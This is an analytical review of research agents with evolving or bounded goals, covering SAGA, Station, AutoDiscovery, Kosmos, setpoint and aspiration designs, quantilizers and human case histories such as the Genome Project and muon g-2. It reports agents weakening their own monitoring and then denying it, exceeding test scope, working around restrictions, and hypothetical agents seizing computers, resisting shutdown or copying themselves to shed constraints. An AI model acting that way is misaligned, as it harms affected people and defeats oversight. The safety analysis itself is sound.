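Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, let the objectives change. Their system, SAGA, starts with a goal in ordinary language, such as designing a safe new antibiotic, and works in two loops. In the outer loop, one agent proposes measurable objectives and another writes code to score candidates against them. The inner loop searches for candidates with high scores. Another agent reports what is wrong with the best candidates, and the outer loop begins again with revised objectives. People can help with both planning and analysis, help only with analysis, or leave everything to the agents.

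The most useful comparison is with the inner loop alone, which kept its initial objectives throughout. On the antibiotic task it over-optimised predicted activity against *E. coli*, and its molecules scored much lower on drug-likeness, a measure of how closely a compound resembles existing drugs. The full system, running without human help, detected that activity and drug-likeness were moving in opposite directions and that its top molecules overused chemical groups that the body breaks down easily. It added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and the next candidates improved on both.

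Du and colleagues then had 28 of SAGA's molecules synthesised. Four of them prevented more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a second agent that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed little toxicity to two kinds of human cell at the lowest dose that stopped the bacteria. SAGA also designed nanobodies, which are small antibodies, to attach to a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. The team tested 24 of these, and three attached to the protein. These are respectable early leads, but the team tested only SAGA's designs in the laboratory, not the inner loop's, so the evidence that changing the objectives helped is a difference in computed scores.

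The benefit may also come from having better objectives rather than from changing them. A chemist who had thought of drug-likeness at the start could have given it to the inner loop as a fixed objective. Du and colleagues found that SAGA's final objectives also improved the results of REINVENT4, an existing molecule-generation program. Revision was useful because nobody had written down the right objectives beforehand, and the over-optimised molecules showed what was missing.

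Some of SAGA's revisions replaced maximisation with something closer to regulation. When designing magnets, it required a measure of a crystal's instability to stay below 0.1 electronvolts per atom. It also truncated some properties, so that raising them further earned nothing. A made-up example shows what truncation adds. Suppose a molecule's score is its activity times its drug-likeness:

| | Activity | Drug-likeness | Score | Score if activity counts only up to 0.70 |
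| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecule A | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Molecule B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Without the limit, A's extra activity makes up for its poor drug-likeness, but B wins easily once the limit applies. Du and colleagues say that such thresholds stop one objective from dominating the others, which is a reason to use tolerance bands that is unrelated to restraining the agent. SAGA can also end a run early once its candidates meet the success criteria.

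Some designs were still wasteful when the goal had an upper limit, though. In a chemical engineering task, an agent rewarded only for purity designed a plant that fully separated butanol from water but included equipment that did nothing. Purity can't exceed 100%, so the agent could meet this goal completely, but the reward didn't penalise extra equipment.

An agent that can rewrite its own measures might also make them easier to satisfy. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, guard against this in a system where the evaluators improve along with the agents they judge. The evaluator stays the same within each stage of the search. At the end of a stage, a new evaluator can replace it only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known answers, and the system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator. On DeepSWE, a set of programming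 tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluators.

The evidence is weaker where there are no right answers. The same approach raised the acceptance rate of AI-written papers from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the reviewers who accepted them were also AIs. A small robotics experiment comes closer to the idea of stepping stones. Agents designed rewards for training a four-legged robot to walk. In some searches, the researchers put a growing obstacle in the robot's path after the first stage. They then tested whether the designs carried over to jumping, which the searches had never scored. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without it.

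### A question without a score

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, removed the score altogether. Their environment, Station, holds six agents running on models from three companies. The agents choose their own lines of research, run experiments, and write messages and papers for one another. Du and Chung gave them the main questions from three recent machine-learning papers and what they needed for experiments, but withheld the papers' findings and switched off internet access. Before the experiment, they had split each paper's findings into a list of 10 to 12 items. An AI grader checked how many of these appeared in the agents' final report with supporting evidence.

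| Question | Findings on the list | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

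The two comparison systems direct their research centrally, and each had at least as much time for experiments as Station had on average. But the systems also differ in their mix of models and in how they organise the work, so Du and Chung don't attribute Station's lead to its lack of central direction.

Station has two devices to keep agents from giving up too soon. A supervisor agent makes the others commit to a line of research for at least 60 rounds and rejects almost every request to change. Each agent also has to review its own work every 50 rounds as an outside expert would. When Du and Chung removed both devices, recovery on the question about internal plans fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project length fell from 67 rounds to 55.5. It is unclear which device mattered because they were removed together, and the test covered one question in three runs. The supervisor's rule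 is the reverse of a stopping rule, since it sets the earliest an agent may quit.

The devices did not stop the agents from drifting towards easier questions. Du and Chung call this a form of the streetlight effect, in which people look where the light is good. It was clearest on the question about time. The original paper explains how networks represent the recent past and how some of them abruptly discard old information. Station's agents often tried instead to get the best memory performance from a network of limited size, and they recovered only 7.4% of the findings about abrupt forgetting. Nobody had given the agents a score, but they adopted memory performance as one, and it has an obvious measure that lets an agent tell whether it is making progress.

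This suggests that an agent given no objective may not remain without one. It needs some way to decide what to do next, and whatever is easy to measure can become its objective. Du and Chung call the agents' work on memory scientifically valuable, but it was not an explanation. A finite list of questions at least specifies what the agent is supposed to explain.

### What a list of known findings can measure

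Station's agents worked without a target, but Du and Chung scored them against a finite list of findings. The agents never saw the list, so it could not influence their work. The score is therefore good evidence that agents can reach findings that experts value without a numerical target. The grading also seems sound, since an author of one of the original papers agreed with the AI grader on 64 of 66 judgements. One weakness is that some of the models may have been trained on the earliest paper, although asking the models directly did not recover most of the findings.

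But agents scored against the list get no credit for a good discovery that the original researchers did not make. Attempts to re-breed particular Picbreeder pictures had a similar problem. To check for overlooked discoveries, Du and Chung asked an author of the paper on internal plans to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not match anything on the list. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or a 2 out of 5, mostly for focusing on minor details. This suggests that the list missed few good discoveries, though the ratings are one person's opinion of alternatives to their own work.

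A list also can't show whether the agents would have kept making discoveries. Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings after 100 rounds and 62.7% after 300. The agents may have run out of ideas, or they may have gone on to find things not on the list. People had also chosen the questions, knowing that each had an interesting answer.

Two other tasks had no list. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's seemingly unrelated output, such as strings of numbers. The agents found that the transfer was strongest when the training method could make changes of medium complexity, and a human team reported the same result at about the same time. A later analysis found that the pattern disappears with better training settings and enough data, so agreement with human researchers does not guarantee that a finding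 is right. The agents also found a way to restore the transfer where it had failed. Du and Chung believe this method is new, and it also worked when they tested it with fondness for other animals.

A stricter test is to judge the quality of the work as a whole. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions. One cause was poor backtracking, which is in tension with Station's rule against changing course. Agents apparently can persist with a bad approach as well as give up too early, and a fixed minimum term can address only the second problem. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML*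 reported on a newer test in which agents have 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures. All five models fell below the target.

### Looking for surprises

AutoDiscovery doesn't even start with a question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, give an LLM a dataset and reward it for testing hypotheses whose results change its mind. To measure a belief, they ask the model many times whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after it sees the result:

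belief = (1 + number of "true" answers so far) / (2 + number of answers so far)

If the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before seeing the result, its belief is 9/12, or 0.75. If it answers "true" only once in 10 after seeing the result, its belief falls to 10/22, or 0.45. This counts as a surprise because the belief has crossed 0.5. With three "true" answers afterwards, the belief would be 0.55 and the result would receive no reward.

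The system was rewarded for finding surprising results. It tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets and found 5–29% more surprises than other ways of searching for them. People with advanced scientific training were also surprised by 67% of the results, compared with 11–21% when the model instead followed its own direct ratings of what was surprising, interesting or useful. However, the human raters found the results of all four methods about equally interesting and about equally useful.

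AutoDiscovery's reward was also flawed because it measured each surprise against the model's original beliefs, so the system could earn it repeatedly for variations on one discovery. Novelty search avoids this problem by keeping an archive. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) let the model consult its earlier results first, and about 37% of the surprises disappeared.

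Correcting the reward changed which hypotheses the search explored, but the number of real surprises stayed almost the same. That number rose by about 31% only when the researchers made the system skip hypotheses that earlier results had largely answered and prefer those least like anything it had tested. As in *ExpEvolve*, the search method mattered at least as much as the objective.

### When the agents stop

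Most of these systems stop because they reach a limit, such as 500 hypotheses or 300 rounds. This caps the resources a project uses but doesn't bound its goal, because the agent could still gain from continuing. AutoDiscovery found surprises almost as quickly at the end of its 500 hypotheses as at the beginning.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with something closer to a bounded goal. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. It writes its reports once it judges that it has met the objective. In one run, it correctly identified the main chemical change in the brains of cooled mice, a result that researchers had not yet published.

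It is doubtful whether Kosmos can tell when it has finished. Scientists who worked with it said that the number of valuable findings grew roughly in line with the number of cycles, up to the 20 they examined, so the findings showed no sign of running out. Independent experts checked 102 statements from its reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, but only 57.9% for those that combined several pieces of evidence into a conclusion. In the mouse study, for example, Kosmos ruled out a competing explanation that its data could not exclude. Deciding that a question has been answered also requires combining evidence into a conclusion, so a research agent that stops when it judges its question answered may often stop with the wrong answer.

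## Whether a bounded research goal restrains the agent that pursues it

Bounded goals are meant to address the worry that a research agent will never have a reason to stop, although an agent that stops too early may hand in a wrong answer. Roland Pihlakas, who tested AI agents with a simulated appetite, argues that setpoints would give an agent a reason to stop.

### The case for agents that can have enough

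Pihlakas models his agent on living things, which have several needs at once and suffer from too much of something as well as too little. He proposes giving the agent several goals, each with its own target, and adding up the squared distances from the targets.

Suppose an astronomy agent has three equally important goals. It must measure a constant to a stated precision, stay near its computing budget, and leave a shared telescope free on most nights. The penalty is the sum of the squared distances from the targets. If the agent misses each target by 2 units, the penalty is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If it meets two targets and misses the third by 6, the penalty is 36. This discourages the agent from taking all the telescope's nights to improve precision. A plain sum of the distances would be 6 in both cases, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the balanced plan.

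Pihlakas also expects such an agent to stop when it has finished its task. Asked for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and, if its other goals are met, does nothing more. A research agent of this kind would measure the half-life of an isotope to within 1%, report it, and leave the reactor alone. Pihlakas accepts that such an agent might do something very harmful while pursuing its goal, but thinks it less likely to harm whole nations.

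The agent also has little to gain from an extreme plan, since a penalty of 4 can fall by at most 4. Pihlakas thinks this makes the agent easier to interrupt, because a maximiser loses all its future reward in a shutdown, while a nearly satisfied regulator loses very little.

A finite list of questions seems to give the agent no reason to avoid shutdown once it has answered the last one. This is less clear for a goal of keeping error below a threshold. A new observation can push the error back over the threshold, and the agent has to be running to reduce it, so it has a lasting reason to avoid shutdown. On this point, the list looks like the safer of the two proposals.

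This restraint depends on targets that the agent can reach. Pihlakas warns that an agent with an unreachable target may damage its other goals trying to reach it. For example, an agent told to measure the Hubble constant to within 0.01% with today's telescopes faces a large, permanent penalty, and squaring makes that penalty outweigh nearly everything else. He applies the same principle to safety checks. An agent that had to be completely sure it had harmed nobody could use the universe's resources on checking, so the checks also need a level that counts as enough.

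### Aiming for a value on average

The SatisfIA project, a largely volunteer effort that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, does without a quantity to maximise. Its agents have an aspiration, meaning that the expected value of some total must equal a given number. Suppose the total is the number of stars whose distances an agent measures, and the aspiration is 20. One observing plan would yield 10 stars on average and another 40. The agent picks the second plan with probability 1/3, because

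(2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 40) = 20

For longer tasks, the agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. At every step, it finds one action with a target at or below its aspiration and another with a target at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that the expected total matches the aspiration. After seeing the result, it adjusts the aspiration to the new situation. The project proved that this works for any aspiration between the lowest and highest expected totals, as long as the agent's model of the world is correct.

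The proof covers only the average outcome. In the project's own example, an agent tasked with returning the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The advantage of an aspiration is that many plans can usually achieve an intermediate value, whereas only one or a few maximise a quantity. A designer can therefore have the agent choose among the many plans that meet the aspiration for safety.

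Choosing well is hard. In another of the project's examples, an agent has a week to bring home 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One rule, meant to keep its aspiration away from the extremes of what was feasible, made it harvest six on each of the first two days. A second rule, meant to prevent extreme daily harvests, made it do nothing for four days and then harvest two, six and six. With both rules, it still harvested six on the first day. Under each rule the agent looked only one step ahead, and the project has since proposed others that make it look further.

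If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, an exact aspiration of 0.95 also requires a research agent to be wrong one time in 20, even when it could easily do better. The project also assumes that engineers write the decision rule by hand rather than letting it emerge from training. This excludes any agent whose decisions come directly from a language model, as they mostly do in current research agents.

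### Minsky's machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The goal is bounded, because the hypothesis is either true or false, but this doesn't limit the resources that might help to answer the question.

Nick Bostrom extended the worry to goals the machine has already met. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After the millionth, it can't be completely certain it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it has a reason to keep counting and inspecting, and to build whatever would help.

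Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its expected reward equals its confidence in its answer. A check that might catch a mistake, and so raises its confidence from 0.990 to 0.999, adds 0.009 to its expected reward. The next check, from 0.999 to 0.9999, adds 0.0009. All the checks together can add at most 0.01, but each one adds something, so the agent always gains by checking again if using resources doesn't reduce its reward.

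Squaring the distance from certainty does little to restrain the agent. A doubt of 0.01 becomes a penalty of 0.0001, and reducing the doubt to 0.001 lowers the penalty by 0.000099. This is about 90 times less than the reduction without squaring, but an agent that loses nothing by using more resources will still pursue it.

A goal is bounded if some reachable state leaves nothing further to gain. "Answer this question correctly" fails this test because an agent can reach the correct answer but can't become certain that it is correct. Even a computer-checked proof leaves a very small doubt, because the hardware may have failed or the question may have been mistranslated into the formal language. The doubt is much larger in the empirical sciences, where the truth may be something nobody has thought of.

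Human mathematicians have the same doubt but stop checking anyway, mainly because they have other things to do. Pihlakas would likewise give the agent other needs to attend to. His critics reply that a capable agent could attend to those needs while a helper carries on with the checking.

### What a confidence threshold leaves open

The obvious repair is to decide that 0.99 is enough. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of a right answer is a satisficer, and it gains nothing by going from 0.990 to 0.999. This cures the endless checking. It does not determine which plan the agent uses to reach 0.99. Here are three made-up plans for settling a conjecture:

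| Plan | Chance of a right answer | Passes at 0.99 | Passes at 0.995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the computers it already has | 0.97 | no | no |
| Rent a data centre for a month | 0.992 | yes | no |
| Seize every computer it can reach | 0.9999 | yes | yes |

A maximiser would choose the third plan in the table. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 might choose the second or the third, depending on which it considers first, and Bostrom points out that it may not think of the reasonable plan first. If the threshold is raised to 0.995, only the third, drastic plan passes, although the person who chose that number may only have wanted to be careful.

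The confidence is also the agent's own estimate, so the agent could raise it by avoiding evidence that might lower it, much as Peirce's friend urged him not to read the newspaper. The threshold could instead apply to the agent's true chance of being right, but the agent can never be certain what that is, so it would again keep checking endlessly.

### Prices, quantilizers and intervals

Penalising the agent for using resources limits the checking more directly. Suppose each round of checks cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth and carries a penalty of 0.001. If the agent starts with 0.990 confidence, the first round gains 0.009, which exceeds the penalty. The second would gain only 0.0009, so the agent stops at 0.999. Even with a penalty of one ten-billionth per round, it stops after eight rounds. Almost any penalty therefore limits the checking, provided the agent can't avoid it.

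An agent that is charged for computing might avoid the charge by taking computers without permission, unless the price somehow covers those too. Critics of mild goals have also described a lazy agent that finds every action slightly unpleasant. Such an agent won't build a fortress around its paperclips, but since copying a program takes little effort, it might copy its own, delete the part that makes it lazy, and let the copy build the fortress.

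Pihlakas agrees that this could happen. He answers that the first agent remains responsible for whatever the copy does, and should count any damage against its own goals before starting the copy. That works only if the agent foresees the damage and has a goal that covers it. He considers setpoints necessary for safety but has never claimed they are sufficient. SatisfIA suggests a rule against causing other agents to maximise, but leaves the problem outside its scope for now.

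Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2015, limits the choice of plan. It starts from a range of ordinary actions, each weighted by how likely a human researcher, say, is to take it. It ranks them by expected result and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was originally. If one ordinary research plan in a million ends in disaster, the quantilizer's risk is therefore at most one in 100,000.

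The same limit applies to discoveries, which is a problem for research. If ordinary researchers would make a certain discovery in one in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it in at most one in 1,000. An even chance of making the discovery requires a q no larger than 1/5,000, which raises the limit on the risk of disaster to one in 200. A quantilizer is therefore a good design for competent, routine research but a poor one for making discoveries that almost no researcher would make.

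The limit holds when an agent chooses among complete plans, but the number of plans grows so quickly that the agent can't rank them all in a long project. It could instead pick each step from the best tenth of the options. Over ten steps, however, this could make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as before.

SatisfIA's repair is to replace the exact aspiration with an interval. If the chance of a right answer must lie between 0.99 and 0.995, renting the data centre passes and seizing every computer fails, which a satisficer's threshold couldn't achieve. (If the top of the interval is the highest value the agent can reach, the design turns back into a satisficer.)

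The interval excludes plans that are too likely to succeed, whether or not they are drastic. It would exclude a short, elegant proof that left almost no doubt. But it would allow an agent to seize every computer and then deliberately give the wrong answer seven times in a thousand, which lowers its chance of success to about 0.993. Excluding that plan still requires separate safety rules.

### Language models with setpoints

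People usually give a language model its goals in words, so experiments are needed to find out whether it behaves like a regulator. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text-only simulations. Each model went through each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step it received a record of all its earlier actions and their rewards, and replied only with numbers.

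In the simplest test of regulation, the model had to control one level in an imaginary body. At each step, it chose how many potatoes to eat. Each potato raised the level by one, and a random change between −5 and +3 also moved it. These changes average −1, so eating about one potato per step holds the level steady. The model lost nothing while the level stayed within 10 of its target. Outside that band, it lost ten points per step for each unit of distance from the target. It also earned a point for every potato, which gave it a slight incentive to keep the level near the top of the band but no incentive to leave the band.

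Both models mostly succeeded at this and readily ate nothing when the level was too high. When they had two independent levels to regulate, both repeatedly drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels in range for about 40 steps, then fed the second at almost every step until it was 227 above its target of 100. In another, its portions of one resource grew by about five at a time until they reached 325. The level ended nearly 11,000 too high, and by then the model was earning 325 points for a meal and losing about 110,000.

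Another simulation had no setpoints. The model divided ten units per step between two stores, and each further unit in a store earned less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first store from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units in that store and 154 in the other. By the paper's formula, that harvest scored about 254 points, while an equal split would have scored about 337. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but some runs still failed.

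Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how many runs failed. They write that some went well to the end, and that in many the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that they prefer individual logs to averages because the failures start at different steps and can affect either level. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs.

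The results may not apply to stronger models. The prompt also included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", which is itself a request to maximise. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that the models were continuing the pattern of their own recent answers, which could make portions grow by five at a time without any drive for more. Another is that training teaches models to add up their rewards linearly, which makes it acceptable to neglect one goal for the sake of another.

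Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for the safety case, because Pihlakas relies on several needs to limit one another, and these models could regulate one need but failed with two. A research agent that has to answer a question and stay near a budget already has two needs to regulate.

### Agents that met an obstacle

Much stronger agents have misbehaved on tasks with a clear end. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases.

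Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, including some in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure, made the same month, that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them later denied it. These were internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

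A bounded goal removes an agent's reason to continue after it succeeds, but doesn't limit what it will do to succeed. Minsky's machine is a poor description of these agents, because an agent that has retrieved the data has hardly any residual doubt to work on and is finished. The trouble came earlier, while the goal was still unmet, and a regulator works hardest when it is far from its setpoint. In September Anthropic had already named recklessness as a recurring problem in earlier incidents, which it described as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

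This is weak evidence about whether bounded goals restrain agents, because nobody ran the same tasks with an open-ended goal for comparison, and the task in a prompt may not be the goal the model acquired in training. The known responses changed the agents' surroundings rather than their goals. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

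A stopping rule could also let the agent finish by honestly reporting failure. Suppose a right answer scores 1, permitted methods succeed 60% of the time, and breaking a restriction after they fail would succeed half the time. If a report of failure scores 0.8, reporting is better than breaking the restriction. The agent still has a reason to try the permitted methods first, because trying them and then reporting any failure has an expected score of 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.92, compared with 0.8 for giving up at once.

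But if breaking the restriction would succeed 95% of the time, the reward for reporting failure has to exceed 0.95, and trying first then adds less than 0.03 to the expected reward. An agent with even a slight aversion to the work might report failure without trying. A penalty for breaking restrictions would allow a lower reward for reporting failure, as long as someone reliably detects the violations.

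## Case histories of research with a stated end point

Human researchers have often worked towards a stated end point. Their records show what they aimed for, whether they stopped when they reached it, and what else they found on the way.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international effort to read the sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters. Its American sponsors told Congress that it would cost about $3 billion and end in 2005. It ended in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by the US institute that led the work. The Human Genome Project Information Archive's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* lists the project's goals beside its results, including these:

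| Goal | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the gene-containing DNA in finished form | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy of the finished sequence | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Letters sequenced per year | 500 million | over 1.4 billion |
| Cost per finished letter | under $0.25 | under $0.09 |
| Single-letter differences between people, mapped | 100,000 | 3.7 million |

The planners chose the accuracy target so that geneticists could compare one person's DNA with another's and find real differences rather than misreadings. Two people differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, so errors would have been about as common as real differences at 99.9% accuracy, but are much rarer than real differences at 99.99%. The 99.99% target still allows about 285,000 errors in the 2.85 billion letters of the finished sequence. At the start, nobody knew whether even 99.9% was feasible. Bruce Alberts, who chaired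 the committee that recommended the project in 1988, recalled that its members had been unsure.

The coverage target is less straightforward because it counts only the part of the genome that contains genes, and a "finished" sequence could have gaps wherever the technology of the day could not read the DNA reliably. In 1998 the planners wrote of completing the whole sequence and labelling any gaps that nobody could close. The 2003 list of goals instead gives the target as 95% of the gene-containing part. That may have been the working definition all along, but it made the goal much easier to meet. *Human genome project completed* (2003), a news report in Genome Biology, called the sequence "not completely complete" and added that it perhaps never would be.

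Filling in the missing 8% of the human genome took another 19 years. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) did this for every chromosome except the Y, which followed a year later. The new sequence added nearly 200 million letters and 1,956 predicted genes, 99 of which probably code for proteins. That is about 0.5% of all protein-coding genes, so NHGRI was right in 2003 that the gaps contained few of them. But the missing regions also include the centromeres, which cells need in order to divide their chromosomes correctly, and the repeated genes for part of the cell's protein-making machinery.

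Stopping the Human Genome Project in 2003 still looks like the right decision. NHGRI said then that closing the remaining gaps would need new technologies and individual research projects rather than more industrial-scale work. Nurk and colleagues later closed them with machines that read much longer stretches of DNA, which the project did not have. Spending another few hundred million dollars on the old machines would probably have achieved little.

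Researchers, however, kept using the unfinished sequence as their standard reference. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) describes errors in it that hindered the search for genetic variants in hundreds of protein-coding genes, some of them medically important. Meeting the target left these errors in place and took away the large organisation that might have kept looking for them.

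After the Human Genome Project sequenced one genome, researchers set new targets. Some had already begun mapping common genetic differences between people, and NHGRI announced that it aimed to sequence anyone's genome for under $1,000. Geneticists have since started on a "pangenome", a reference built from many people's DNA.

NHGRI listed several "bonus" results, such as drafts of the mouse and rat genomes, but these were mostly more of the sequencing centres' usual work. The number of genes was a bigger surprise. Many geneticists had expected about 100,000, and Nurk and colleagues count 19,969 that code for proteins. Nobody had made the number of genes a target, but sequencing the whole genome was bound to show roughly how many there were.

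### The muon's magnetism

The muon is a short-lived, heavier relative of the electron, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. The magnet's strength is described by a number, g, which is exactly 2 in the simplest theory. Other particles that briefly appear around the muon make g slightly larger. The fractional excess, a = (g − 2)/2, depends on every kind of particle that exists, so a gap between its measured and predicted values could be a sign of undiscovered particles.

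An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York measured a to 0.54 parts per million and found such a gap. Physicists then moved its magnet to Fermilab, near Chicago, to measure it again. Grange, Guarino and colleagues (2015), in *Muon (g-2) Technical Design Report*, set the goal at 0.14 parts per million, or 140 parts per billion. An earlier error budget, in *Latest on the muon g-2 from experiment* (2012), shows how the figure arises from 0.10 for the limited number of muons and 0.07 for each of the two frequencies that the experiment compares:

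√(0.10² + 0.07² + 0.07²) = 0.14

The reason for wanting this precision was the gap. In units of 10⁻¹¹, it was 286 by one estimate, with an uncertainty of about 63 from the experiment and 49 from the theory:

286 / √(63² + 49²) = 3.6 standard deviations

Physicists usually want five standard deviations before they claim a discovery. An experiment accurate to 0.14 parts per million has an uncertainty of 16 in these units, which would raise the significance to 5.5 standard deviations if neither the gap between measurement and theory nor the theory itself changed.

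That doesn't single out 0.14 parts per million as the target. *The Physics Case for the New Muon (g-2) Experiment* (2007) describes a proposal for 0.2 parts per million and says some physicists wanted 0.1. On the same assumptions, these would give 5.3 and 5.7 standard deviations, so the choice hardly matters unless the theory also improves, as the planners expected.

The collaboration took data from 2018 to 2023 and then stopped. In *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) report a final uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. They could not see their result while they worked, because Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration had set a clock to a secret frequency and revealed it only after the analysis was final. This prevented the collaboration from ending its search for mistakes as soon as the answer looked right,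 which is a danger for any researcher who decides when to finish.

With more data, the collaboration identified three corrections to its earlier runs, including one for a sign error. All three happened to shift the result in the same direction. Together they moved the result from the second and third runs by 98 parts per billion, about half the uncertainty of the value published in 2023. That uncertainty, 0.2 parts per million, had met the goal of the older proposal. A team with that goal could have stopped there and might never have found the errors, although they were too small to change any conclusion.

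The prediction changed much more. Most of its uncertainty comes from the short-lived pairs of quarks (the particles inside protons) that appear around the muon. In 2020 the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, a group of physicists who maintain the recommended prediction, calculated the quarks' contribution from experiments that collide electrons with their antiparticles. In 2025 the group instead used computer calculations based on the equations of the strong nuclear force. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), the contribution rose from 6,931 ± 40 to 7,132 ± 61 in the same units. The measured value of a is about 5.8 standard deviations above the 2020 prediction but 0.6 above the 2025 prediction.

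The experimenters beat their target for measuring the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, but the evidence for new particles that had motivated it largely disappeared. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that the original intention was "to provide a conclusive statement" on that evidence. Such a statement also needs a reliable prediction, which the target did not cover. The prediction's uncertainty is now about four times that of the measurement.

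The prediction may change again. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, say that their calculation eliminates the gap, and they put its precision at 0.45%. However, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated a smaller part of the quarks' effect and found that it differs by 4.6 standard deviations from values based on the collision experiments, excluding a recent one that disagrees with the older ones. Nobody has explained why the collision experiments disagree. Their disagreement, which no design report anticipated, is arguably the most interesting result of the whole effort.

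Another team has already proposed a measurement to better than 0.1 parts per million in *CANTON-μ Proposal* (2025). It is hard to see what that would settle until theoretical predictions are similarly precise.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years to test these predictions. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, and entrants submit their predictions.

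The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom). The score is the average:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all within 8 scores 89.5.

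Moult informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with an experiment, though this was not a rule of the contest. The standard was reasonable because two experiments on the same protein give slightly different shapes, so beyond some point a higher score may only mean that a prediction has matched one experiment's errors. It was in effect a tolerance set by measurement uncertainty.

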